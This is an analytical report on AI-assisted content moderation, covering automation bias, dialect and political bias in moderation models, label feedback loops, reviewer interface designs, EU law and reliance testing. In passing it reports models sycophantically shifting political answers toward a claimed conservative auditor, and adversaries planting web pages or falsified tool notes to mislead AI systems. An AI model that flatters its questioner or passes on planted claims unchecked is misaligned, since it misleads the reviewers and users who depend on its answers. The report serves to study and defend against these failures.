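The statistics support much less than this. Only the result for threats differs significantly between the groups. With ten comparisons, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The new bias toward links is especially doubtful. The average shift was only about 15% larger with suggestions, and it became significant mainly because participants' judgments varied less.

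The experiment was designed to detect effects of half a standard deviation, but most differences between the groups were closer to a tenth. Detecting a difference that small would usually take nearly 800 pairs of judgments, and each comparison had at most about 100. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people lean toward merchants when these elements are present, but weak evidence about how AI advice affects that lean.

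The study also didn't use a real AI. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, based on the verdicts and reasons of Dianping users who had voted on the original disputes, and kept the suggested verdict the same when they altered a statement. A real model might treat "this is the platform's rule" as evidence and repeat it, which could make the bias stronger than it was in the study.

The suggestions were framed as reasons for the favored side, reasons against the other side, or both. Only reasons against the other side changed participants' choices significantly (p = 0.008), moving them toward the consumer. Participants said these reasons exposed flaws in the argument, while reasons for the favored side mostly repeated what they already thought.

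### Dialects and languages

Much of the evidence on unequal treatment comes from models tested without human moderators. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were in African American English. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as signs of hate speech.

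The services over-flagged reclaimed slurs, replies to hateful posts, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. The same group can therefore lose more of its own posts and get less protection from hateful ones. A highlight on the word "black" would draw a reviewer's attention to the wrong thing in both harmless posts and coded hate.

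Dialect need not cause such errors. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, White and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 disinformation detectors on 50 English dialects. Some failed on dialect text, but one multilingual model averaged 97.2% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2025) found that dialect affected language models' toxicity judgments, but that getting the models to match human judgments at all was the more persistent problem.

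Differences between languages may be harder to fix. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, using hateful statements and harmless ones that looked similar. The system did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but were still close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew as the systems improved.

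These test cases are deliberately hard, so they are a poor guide to how often a system errs on ordinary posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic sample of 540,000 tweets labeled by trained native speakers. None of the detectors it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, could reliably separate hate from other content in any language, and they did particularly badly in non-European languages.

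The detectors were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best detectors scored highest. But on average, 38% of the top 0.5% were offensive but not hateful, typically because they contained profanity without attacking a protected group. The scores were therefore useful for deciding which tweets to show reviewers early, but too unreliable to justify displaying "likely hate speech" next to a tweet.

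Assistance that helps overall can leave speakers of a language worse off if the model is weak in that language. In the invented example used earlier, assistance stopped reducing misses once the AI was wrong on more than 29% of violating items. Suppose the AI is wrong on 45% of violating items in one language. Reviewers in that language would miss 27% with assistance, compared with 20% without it. If only 5% of violating items are in that language, and reviewers miss 10% in the others, the overall miss rate would still be about 11%, a large improvement for the platform.

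Standard tests may not reveal this. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and found them still largely designed for English and other well-resourced languages. Sabadin and colleagues add that if a platform reports only false positives, the language its system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A system that barely detects hate in a language will rarely flag any posts, including harmless ones.

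### Political slant behind a stable accuracy score

An accuracy figure can also fail to show political bias. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave language models short descriptions (personas) of people with strong political views and had the models judge hate speech from those perspectives. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, averaged 78.0% accuracy without personas and 78.3% with them.

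The share of posts flagged ranged from 31.5% with economically right-wing, socially authoritarian personas to 36.7% with economically left-wing, socially libertarian ones, a difference of about 520 posts in the 10,000-post test. The left-wing personas caught more hate speech but also flagged more harmless posts, so accuracy hardly changed.

When posts attacked political groups, the same model tended to flag more of those aimed at its persona's own side. With left-wing personas, it flagged 65% of the posts about Democrats and 56% of those about Republicans. With right-wing personas, the figures were 49% and 68%. Because the researchers assigned these views, the results don't establish that a moderation model has such a slant by default, but they show that a platform could use a slanted model and see nothing unusual in its accuracy figures.

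Asking a model about its politics is a poor way to check it for bias. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires and varied how the person asking described themselves. When that person claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. Someone claiming to be a progressive Democrat got much the same answers as someone who gave no identity. A platform would learn more by giving its model pairs of posts that differ only in the party they attack.

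### A small shift over a million decisions

Small tilts matter because of scale. Take a million borderline posts, each with an even chance of removal. If reviewers decide independently, the number of removals varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(n · p · (1 − p)) = √(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500

The total would almost always fall within 1,500 of the expected 500,000. If the AI's notes raised the chance of removal from 50% to 52%, the expected total would rise by 20,000, or 40 standard deviations.

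Independent errors are just as bad for the people whose posts are wrongly removed, but they affect all sides roughly equally. With a consistent shift, all 20,000 extra posts removed could come from supporters of one party or speakers of one dialect.

Real reviewers, unlike coins, differ in strictness. Suppose 1,000 reviewers judge 1,000 posts each, and their personal removal rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The standard deviation of the total then rises from 500 to about 1,700, which is still less than a tenth of 20,000, because personal leanings in different directions mostly cancel out.

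People also share biases, and shared biases don't cancel out. In *Power Echoes*, participants who saw no suggestions leaned toward merchants in several situations. An unaided workforce could therefore be as biased as the AI, and good assistance might reduce that bias.

A shift of this size is also easy to miss in an experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 52%, researchers would need about 9,800 independent decisions in each group. *Power Echoes* had 1,750 per group. A platform that makes a million decisions can easily collect enough, provided some reviewers make theirs without seeing the AI's notes.

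### Is a consistent bias easier to fix?

One strong reply is that a consistent bias is better than scattered human ones because a platform can find and correct it. Germani and Spitale measured the effect of an author's nationality by giving a model the same text ten times and changing only the attribution. This wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the text. A platform that found such an effect could stop giving its model the author's country, which would be much quicker than retraining its reviewers.

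But someone first has to make the comparison that reveals the bias. Measuring overall accuracy would not have revealed the political slant in Civelli and colleagues' experiment, and checking the roofer summaries sentence by sentence would not reveal what they left out. A correction can also cause new harm. Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a system less sensitive to a dialect, so that it flags fewer harmless posts, also reduces protection for the people who speak it.

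Detecting a bias also requires labels that don't share it. Such labels are harder to get once reviewers work with the AI, because its errors can enter the labels the platform would use to look for those errors.

### How suggestions change the labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much a model's suggestions change the labels people give. They recruited 410 people online to label excerpts from community discussions. In the main experiment, the discussions were about COVID-19 in New York, and the 20 possible labels covered themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labeled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some people worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

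Without help, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. This rose to between 81% and 87% when people saw the suggestions, depending on the presentation. When the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance, the share of suggestions that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%. People who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster, though part of the extra time was spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

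The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The model's answers were the same both times, so the whole increase came from the change in the labels. A Llama model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

The suggestions also raised the number of excerpts given the label for basing vaccine decisions on data, from 4 of 200 when people worked unaided to 19. If a platform used assisted labels to estimate how common a violation was, it could report a nearly fivefold rise even though what people posted hadn't changed.

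The assisted labels may not have been worse. With 20 labels to keep in mind, unaided people may have overlooked some that the model correctly suggested, and they often disagreed with one another. The participants were also not experts, and they were looking for themes, not applying a platform's rules. The two F1 scores alone can't show whether the suggestions improved the labels or only made them more like GPT-4's.

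### The feedback loop

The same thing can happen on a platform, where reviewers' decisions can train the next model, as at Meta, and serve as the standard for measuring the current one. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) write in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that labeling training data is a growing part of human reviewers' work.

A platform can misjudge a model's accuracy if it calculates it as the share of items on which reviewers agree with the model. In an invented example, the model is right about 80% of items and reviewers working alone are right about 90%, with independent errors. With assistance, reviewers accept 97% of the model's right verdicts.

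| Source of the labels | Labels that are right | Model's measured accuracy | Model's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reviewers | 90% | 74% | 80% |
| Assisted reviewers who accept 20% of wrong verdicts | 93.6% | 81.6% | 80% |
| Assisted reviewers who accept 60% of wrong verdicts | 85.6% | 89.6% | 80% |

The model's measured accuracy rises with assistance in both cases, although the labels improve in one and get worse in the other. Measured accuracy is highest when reviewers make the most mistakes. Even without assistance, it is 6 points too low, because the platform counts some of the reviewers' errors as the model's.

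Agreement between reviewers can mislead in the same way. It tends to rise when several people see the same suggestion, yet researchers and platforms often take it as a sign that labels are reliable.

Training a new model on assisted reviewers' decisions can preserve the old model's errors, because training tends to average out scattered mistakes but reproduces consistent ones. Suppose the old model wrongly flags a harmless phrase that is common in one dialect. If unaided reviewers wrongly remove 10% of posts with that phrase, most of the labels are right, and the new model will probably learn that the phrase is harmless. If assisted reviewers accept 60% of the wrong flags, most of the labels repeat the error, and the new model will probably learn it too.

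### Labels from people who have not seen the AI's answer

Unaided labels break this loop because the model's answer can't influence them. If the model flags the dialect phrase and unaided reviewers usually allow it, the platform can see the disagreement, correct the training data, and measure whether the next model does better.

This works only if the platform keeps the two kinds of label apart. It needs to record whether a reviewer saw AI assistance and what that assistance contained, so that assisted decisions don't end up in the test data by accident. The sample also has to include posts that the model cleared, so that reviewers can find the violations it missed. The reviewers need to know the language or dialect well. Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each tweet independently, so their standard for judging GPT-5.1 did not depend on any model's labels.

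Unaided people have biases too. According to Sabadin and colleagues, five classifiers trained in 2019 on separate sets of human-labeled tweets were all biased against African American English. Another study found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate that dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. So although comparing assisted with unaided labels can show whether the AI is changing decisions, deciding which labels are right may take further review by people who know the community.

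Labels from a second AI model would be cheaper, but two models can make the same mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues found that Llama's labels matched GPT-4's (F1 of 0.62) better than those of unaided people (0.44). Showing the second model the first one's output may also bias it toward the same answer, much as it would a person.

*Trusting the Tool*, an October 2026 study of software security, tested this kind of deference. Language models looked for vulnerabilities in code using notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. When the notes falsely described a safety check as present, the models' detection rate for real vulnerabilities was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. Accuracy never fell significantly when the notes falsely described a check as missing, because the models often looked for the check and found it.

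The pattern resembles the one in mammography, where readers coped better with false alarms than with missing warnings. In moderation, a model might receive "no violation found" from an older classifier before writing its note, and could pass that judgment to the reviewer without checking it.

Telling the models to treat such assurances as unverified claims seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared on new data. Having the model check each claim in a separate step and then showing it which claims had failed worked better. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false and did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

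## Interface and workflow guardrails

No platform can prevent every AI error, so some of the protection has to come from how reviewers work with the AI. A platform can change when the AI's answer appears, what form it takes, or who sees it. Researchers have studied five designs that could keep a reviewer's judgment independent.

| Design | What changes for the reviewer | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
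| Deciding first | Records a verdict before the AI's answer appears | Anchoring on the AI's verdict |
| Evidence without a verdict | Sees sources and quotations but no conclusion | Accepting a conclusion unchecked |
| Arguments for and against | Sees the case for and against several verdicts | Overlooking the alternatives |
| Selective assistance | Gets AI help only on content the AI handles well | Wrong advice on content the AI handles badly |
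| Unaided second reviewer | A colleague judges the same item without AI | One wrong note misleading everyone who judges the item |

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design as one of three kinds of "cognitive forcing", which make it harder to accept advice without thinking. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements. Some people had to answer before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to click a button to see it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for it.

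On questions the AI got wrong, 49% of people working without it found the right ingredient. The share was 8% when the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, and 27% in the forcing designs. Forcing recovered a little under half of the loss, while average accuracy over all questions stayed about the same (57% against 56%). The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that making people decide first works better than making them wait briefly.

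Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Participants who trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it also did worse when it was wrong, so a platform shouldn't choose a design by asking reviewers which one they like. But it can't ignore their frustration, because *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can itself reduce performance.

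Deciding first also makes people less likely to accept good advice. Berger and colleagues found that people who disagree with the AI adopt its advice only 34% of the time when it is right and reject it 80% of the time when it is wrong. The table below applies those rates to the earlier invented example, in which the AI is wrong on 5% of ordinary violating items and 60% of those from one adversary. It assumes that the AI's errors are independent of errors in the reviewer's first decision.

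| Invented example | Ordinary items missed | Adversary's items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided review | 20% | 20% |
| AI's answer visible from the start | 10% | 33% |
| Reviewer decides first | 14% | 27% |

On these figures, having moderators decide first undoes about half the damage on the adversary's items but loses about two-fifths of the benefit on ordinary ones. The platform also gets an unaided label for every item, which it can use to check the AI.

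All of this depends on reviewers taking the first decision seriously. Reviewers with a long queue could easily enter a careless guess just to see the AI's answer. The effect may also not carry over to every kind of judgment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

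### Evidence without a verdict

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller objects that cognitive forcing still centers on a recommendation, because people receive explanations only of the machine's own decision. A platform could instead show the reviewer what the AI found without a recommendation.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on fact-checking. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual participants were right 75.1% of the time.

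On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided participants reached 71.3%. Using the AI's verdict when it was confident and the participants' vote otherwise raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of showing the AI's work to people judging the difficult sentences. The table gives individual accuracy for three of the nine.

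| What participants saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no assistance |
| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | No significant change | No significant change |

Quoted evidence was the only form of assistance that helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing people only the AI's verdict didn't significantly mislead them, but adding reasoning or a confidence level did. When people who saw quoted evidence voted on the difficult sentences, accuracy on the whole set rose to 91.3%.

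The benefit disappeared with practice. In a later round, participants from the same pool were 82.7% accurate on the whole set without help, and seeing evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were without help. Professional reviewers have far more practice than these participants, so evidence may add little on content they know well.

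Evidence also takes time to read. Participants took about four minutes to judge each sentence, while Snapchat's reviewers took 18 seconds per post. The AI also still chooses what to quote. Jain and colleagues didn't test planted sources, but three favorable pages prepared by a fraudster could make the tent shop look honest even if the AI gave no verdict. The design also helps little when the facts are clear and the dispute is about the rule, as with the post urging neighbors to make a roofer "sorry".

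### Arguments for and against

Another design, which Miller calls evaluative AI, presents the case for and against several answers without recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with an ordinary recommendation in a task close to moderation. The researchers asked 450 people in Germany, who were not professional reviewers, to report illegal posts on a mock social network.

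Each participant saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and had to select the provision of German law that an illegal post broke. The illegal posts involved banned symbols, incitement to crime, incitement to hatred, or drug sales. Of the 450 participants, 150 worked without AI, 150 saw one recommended provision with a short reason, and 150 saw arguments for and against different provisions.

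In both assisted groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, the arguments also gave stronger support for the wrong provision and weaker material on the alternatives. The table shows how many people still chose the right provision.

| AI output | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

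The 28-point advantage when the AI's output was wrong is large and statistically clear. The advantage was greatest when the AI favored a closely related provision, and much smaller when it favored an irrelevant one, which people caught more easily anyway. The 4.7-point disadvantage when the output was correct was not statistically significant, but the experiment couldn't establish that the two designs were equally accurate.

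Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two assisted groups, so the results don't show whether either design was better than no AI.

Which design produces fewer errors depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong on a share e of items, the expected error rates, in percent, are

one recommendation: 13.3 · (1 − e) + 54.0 · e = 13.3 + 40.7e

arguments for and against: 18.0 · (1 − e) + 26.0 · e = 18.0 + 8.0e

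The two are equal when 32.7e = 4.7, so arguments for and against give fewer errors once the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. This threshold is a rough estimate, because chance could have moved the 4.7-point difference by about 8 points either way, which would put the threshold anywhere from zero to about 32%.

An adversary makes it harder to choose between a recommendation and arguments. If the AI is wrong on 5% of ordinary items, the error rate is 15.3% with a recommendation and 18.4% with arguments. If it is wrong on 60% of the adversary's items, the error rate on those items is 37.7% with a recommendation and 22.8% with arguments. A platform that looked only at its average error rate would choose the recommendation, which the adversary would also prefer.

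A platform could avoid some of this conflict by using arguments only where they are most useful. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest using them when the AI has low confidence or the person disagrees with it. It would also make sense to use them for ads from new accounts, because an adversary may be able to make the AI confidently wrong.

When the AI was right, participants took a median of 236 seconds to decide with arguments and 204 with a recommendation, a difference of borderline statistical significance. These times are long partly because participants also had to write reasons for their reports. Even so, reading several arguments would considerably slow down a reviewer who normally spends 18 seconds on a post.

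Choosing the right provision more often didn't lead to better reports. Trained coders rated the participants' written reasons on four measures, including coverage of the legal elements and depth of reasoning, and the ratings didn't differ reliably among the three groups.

There was also no sign that arguments reduced over-removal. When the AI had favored an overly broad provision, 91.7% of people who saw arguments chose a severe penalty such as removal or suspension, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one recommendation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment provides little evidence about wrongly reported posts, because the researchers excluded people who had reported harmless ones.

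Listing several answers may not be enough without objections to them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed people three answers from an AI in random order, each with a short supporting reason. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong but the right one was on the list, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on a set of questions about AI deception, and 16% on a set about human conversations. The tasks differ too much from those in the German experiment for a direct comparison, but objections may have helped people there reject the wrong provision.

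Li and colleagues propose a more adversarial version for Community Notes. Before volunteers rate a note, one AI would look for misused sources, counter-evidence and faulty logic, and another would defend the note. The volunteers would then judge a debate instead of researching every claim from scratch.

This proposal is untested. The closest evidence comes from the DeepMind experiment, where showing people opposing cases neither misled nor helped them. That version had at least twice as much text as any other, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides, so a better debate might help. But if the only pages about a shop come from the fraudster, both AIs may accept the same false facts and argue about something else.

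### Showing assistance only where it is reliable

A platform could also withhold AI help where the AI does badly. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) studies a related arrangement, in which people decide in advance what content to trust a model with. The model acts alone on that content, and people or another system handle the rest.

In the experiment, most of the 240 online workers searched a collection of comments, looked at a model's predictions and wrote roughly ten rules each. A typical rule let the model report a comment containing a certain word if the model classified it as toxic. The other workers wrote keyword rules, which reported every comment containing a certain word.

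On Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, conditional delegation was more precise than either the model alone or plain keyword rules. On Reddit comments, which resembled that data less, conditional delegation was more precise than the model alone but not more precise than the keyword rules. The model alone was weak on Reddit, where only 58% of the comments it flagged were toxic, even with a strict cut-off.

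The same approach could determine when reviewers see a note, though the experiment didn't test this. A platform might show highlights on openly abusive English posts but withhold the AI's verdict on satire, or on posts in a dialect the model classifies poorly. In the earlier example of a language where the AI was wrong on 45% of violating items, hiding its notes would reduce misses from 27% to 20%.

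The platform would lose any good advice the AI could have given on the withheld items. It would also have to keep checking where the AI is reliable, because content and models change. Lai and colleagues let a version of their model report comments on a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because of its many false positives.

Selective assistance is weakest against people who can choose where to attack. If the AI has a good record on ads from long-established accounts, a fraudster has a reason to steal such an account. Reviewers might also trust a note more once they know the platform shows only reliable notes, which would make the remaining errors harder to catch.

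Using the AI's confidence to make the choice has a similar weakness. When the DeepMind researchers combined human and AI verdicts, they kept the AI's answer wherever it was confident, so people could not correct its confident mistakes. For this reason, Shi and colleagues recommend testing designs specifically on confidently wrong answers.

### A second reviewer without assistance

A colleague working without AI help can't be misled by a wrong AI note, as long as they don't see the note, the first reviewer's verdict or any discussion of the case. People without AI help often catch errors that an AI makes. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions about matters such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Groups of three unaided people voted for the right answer 62.5% of the time, and a model in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet series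 was right 65.3% of the time.

The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so they corrected 36.7% of its errors. Those who saw three suggested answers from an AI corrected only 20.6%, although their overall accuracy was almost the same at 61.7%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and don't prove that the suggestions caused the drop.

In the earlier invented example, assisted reviewers miss 33% of the adversary's items and 10% of ordinary ones. Suppose an unaided reviewer also checks each item and independently misses 20% of both kinds, and a third person correctly settles every disagreement. The miss rate would fall to about 7% for the adversary's items and 2% for ordinary ones.

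Those are large gains, but they require at least twice as much reviewing, plus the work of settling disagreements. Reviewing a random tenth of items twice would reduce the adversary's success rate from 33% to just under 31%. A small sample can reveal a problem, but it prevents few misses. If reviewers are scarce, it makes more sense to give second reviews to items where a mistake would do serious harm or an adversary has much to gain.

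Settling disagreements between people and the model is also difficult. In the study by Shi and colleagues, picking the right answer whenever either the model or the unaided group had it would have given 78.0% accuracy. The researchers tested automatic rules for choosing between human and AI answers in 260 configurations. Even the best rule for each configuration did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than the better source alone. A platform would probably need a person with enough time to examine the original evidence.

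On the other 22% of questions, both the model and the unaided group were wrong. Moderation has similar cases, such as a forged document that deceives everyone who sees it. A second AI would probably help less than a second person, because the errors of the two AI models in this study overlapped more than those of a model and a human group.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the article requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that supplies it, to enable the people who oversee the system "to remain aware" of automation bias. The organization that uses the system, called the deployer, must separately assign oversight to suitably competent people.

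Content moderation mostly falls outside this requirement. A system counts as high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or safety component, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The areas listed there include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, migration and employment, but not content moderation. Because employment is listed, a system that evaluates reviewers' performance could be high-risk even when the tool that advises them is not.

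The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU adopted a delay in June. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products. The delay changes the timetable but not the Act's basic structure, as *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) notes of the agreement behind it.

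The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 20(6) requires online platforms, except most small ones, to decide users' complaints about moderation under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means such as an AI model.

Article 20(6) covers complaints, not the original decision. It doesn't specify how closely staff must examine each case or require the platform to hide the AI's earlier note. A qualified person could therefore decide an appeal after reading the same wrong summary as the first reviewer, so complying with the article doesn't guarantee the user an independent second look.

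### Warnings, time and authority

One objection to Article 14 is that awareness of automation bias does little for people who lack the time or authority to disagree with a machine. Laux and Ruschemeier make the related criticism that only the provider has a duty to enable this awareness, although the bias also depends on the workplace, which the deployer controls. They add that a breach would be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased person would have decided.

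The DeepMind experiments give the objection some support. The interface warned participants in several places that the AI's evidence could mislead them and its rating could be wrong, but they still relied on the AI too much when they saw its reasoning and verdict. The warnings were clearly not enough to prevent this, though they may have helped a little, which the experiments could not test because they had no comparison group without warnings.

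Giving reviewers more time per post reduces the number they can judge. At 18 seconds per post, a reviewer could judge 1,600 posts in eight hours without breaks. Spending four minutes on one post in twenty would reduce the total to about 990, a drop of 38%. Spending four minutes on one in a hundred would reduce it by only 11%. Careful review is therefore much more practical if the platform chooses the right posts for it.

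Shi and colleagues found that large increases in completion time did not consistently improve accuracy. Reviewers with extra time still need a reason to doubt the AI's note, and a specific warning can provide one. For example, "This description comes only from the shop's own page" shows them what to check, while "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every note.

Reviewers need to be able to override the AI in practice as well as on paper. The AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems can override the output and have the necessary authority and support. A platform could give its reviewers the same formal power but still discourage them from using it, for example by making it more work to disagree with the AI or by counting disagreement as an error.

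To avoid this, a platform could make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy, and let reviewers send a doubtful item to a slower queue without lowering their productivity scores. It could also judge their accuracy against carefully checked decisions instead of the AI's verdicts. Without these changes, even a reviewer who spots the AI's mistake may have good reason to leave it uncorrected. No published experiment seems to have tested the changes with professional reviewers.

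## How to test an assisted review process

To find out whether guardrails like these work, a platform has to test its own reviewers with its own AI. Measuring the AI's accuracy is not enough, because reviewers may reject its good advice or follow its bad advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on only half. One group saw just the verdict, and its accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. The other group also saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted, and its accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%.

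Both groups got their advice from the same model, so the model's accuracy can't explain why one group got slightly worse and the other improved. A trust survey wouldn't have revealed the difference, since the two groups trusted the AI almost equally (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale).

### Measuring reliance

Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 items that violate policy. They record a first judgment, see the AI's advice, and then make a final decision. All the figures are invented.

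| First judgment | AI's advice | Items | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 715 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| All | | 1,000 | 863 | 137 |

The table yields five measures:

- Accuracy without assistance is the share of first judgments that were right: (720 + 80) / 1,000 = 80%.
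- Accuracy with assistance is the share of final decisions that were right: 863 / 1,000 = 86.3%.
- Over-reliance is the share of wrong-advice items on which the final decision was wrong: (24 + 18) / 100 = 42%.
- Under-reliance is the share of right-advice items on which the final decision was wrong: (5 + 90) / 900 = 10.6%.
- The reversal rate is the share of correct first judgments that reviewers abandoned after wrong advice: 24 / 80 = 30%.

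Because every item in the table is violating, the over-reliance rate is the m_w of the earlier formula, and the under-reliance rate is m_r.

The over-reliance rate somewhat overstates the AI's harm, because in 18 of the 42 cases the reviewer had already made the mistake and the AI only confirmed it. The reversal rate, used by Schemmer and colleagues, leaves such cases out. In their experiment it was 28% for people who saw only the verdict and 31% for those who also saw highlights, a difference that could easily be chance. The highlights did make people more likely to accept correct advice after a wrong first answer (39% of cases, against 30% without them).

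In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreement on how to measure reliance. Ten experiments used final decisions, and another ten also used the first judgment. The same behavior could therefore score 42% in one study and 30% in another. Only two of the 22 experiments tested people with relevant expertise, which is another reason for platforms to run their own.

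Schemmer and colleagues also set a demanding standard, calling reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. The reviewers in the table don't meet it, because the AI alone was right 90% of the time. That isn't enough reason to remove them, since an average is little guide to how the process handles targeted attacks.

Measuring reversals requires reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer, which itself reduces over-reliance. A platform that normally shows the answer from the start can instead take items on which the AI is wrong, give them to two random groups of reviewers, and show the AI's answer to only one group. If 80% of the unaided decisions are right and 58% of the assisted ones are, the AI's answer must have reversed at least 22 of every 80 correct judgments, or 27.5%.

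### Four kinds of test

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly withholding assistance | Harm or benefit on ordinary items | Attacks that affect few items |
| Seeding errors | Reviewers following wrong advice | How easily an outsider can cause wrong advice |
| Pairing items | Unequal treatment of groups or languages | Errors that affect both versions equally |
| Attacking the whole path | Planted text, false claims and repeated attempts that succeed | How common such attacks are, and methods the testers didn't try |

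### Withholding assistance at random

In the simplest test, software randomly picks perhaps 5% of items as they enter the queue and hides all AI output on them. The same reviewers judge both these and the assisted items, in the same shifts and under the same rules. Experts then establish the right answer for a sample of each group, without knowing which items were assisted. Random selection avoids the main weakness of the Google pilot's before-and-after design.

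The test doesn't have to be large. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% miss rate from a 20% one, the platform needs about 200 violating items in each group. If one item in ten is violating, it must hide the AI's output on about 2,000 items. But only about four of the 200 violating items would come from an adversary who posts 2% of them.

Withholding useful assistance also causes reviewers to miss more violations. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 20% without assistance, then withholding it on 5% of 10,000 violating items lets through 50 extra violations. The platform can catch most of these by sending the items to a second, assisted reviewer after recording the first decision.

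Reviewers who normally work with the AI may do unusually badly on the occasional item they review without it, which would make the AI seem more helpful than it is. To check for this, a platform could have a rotating group of reviewers work unaided for several weeks at a time.

### Seeding errors

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong piece of AI assistance that tests whether reviewers catch it. A platform can run such a test without affecting any user:

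1. Choose old items that have a firmly established right answer and need no further action.
2. Attach wrong advice to some of them, preferably based on mistakes the AI has really made, and right advice to others, so that an old item isn't itself a clue.
3. Mix them into the normal queue at a low rate.
4. Record the reviewers' decisions, but don't enforce them or use them as training data.
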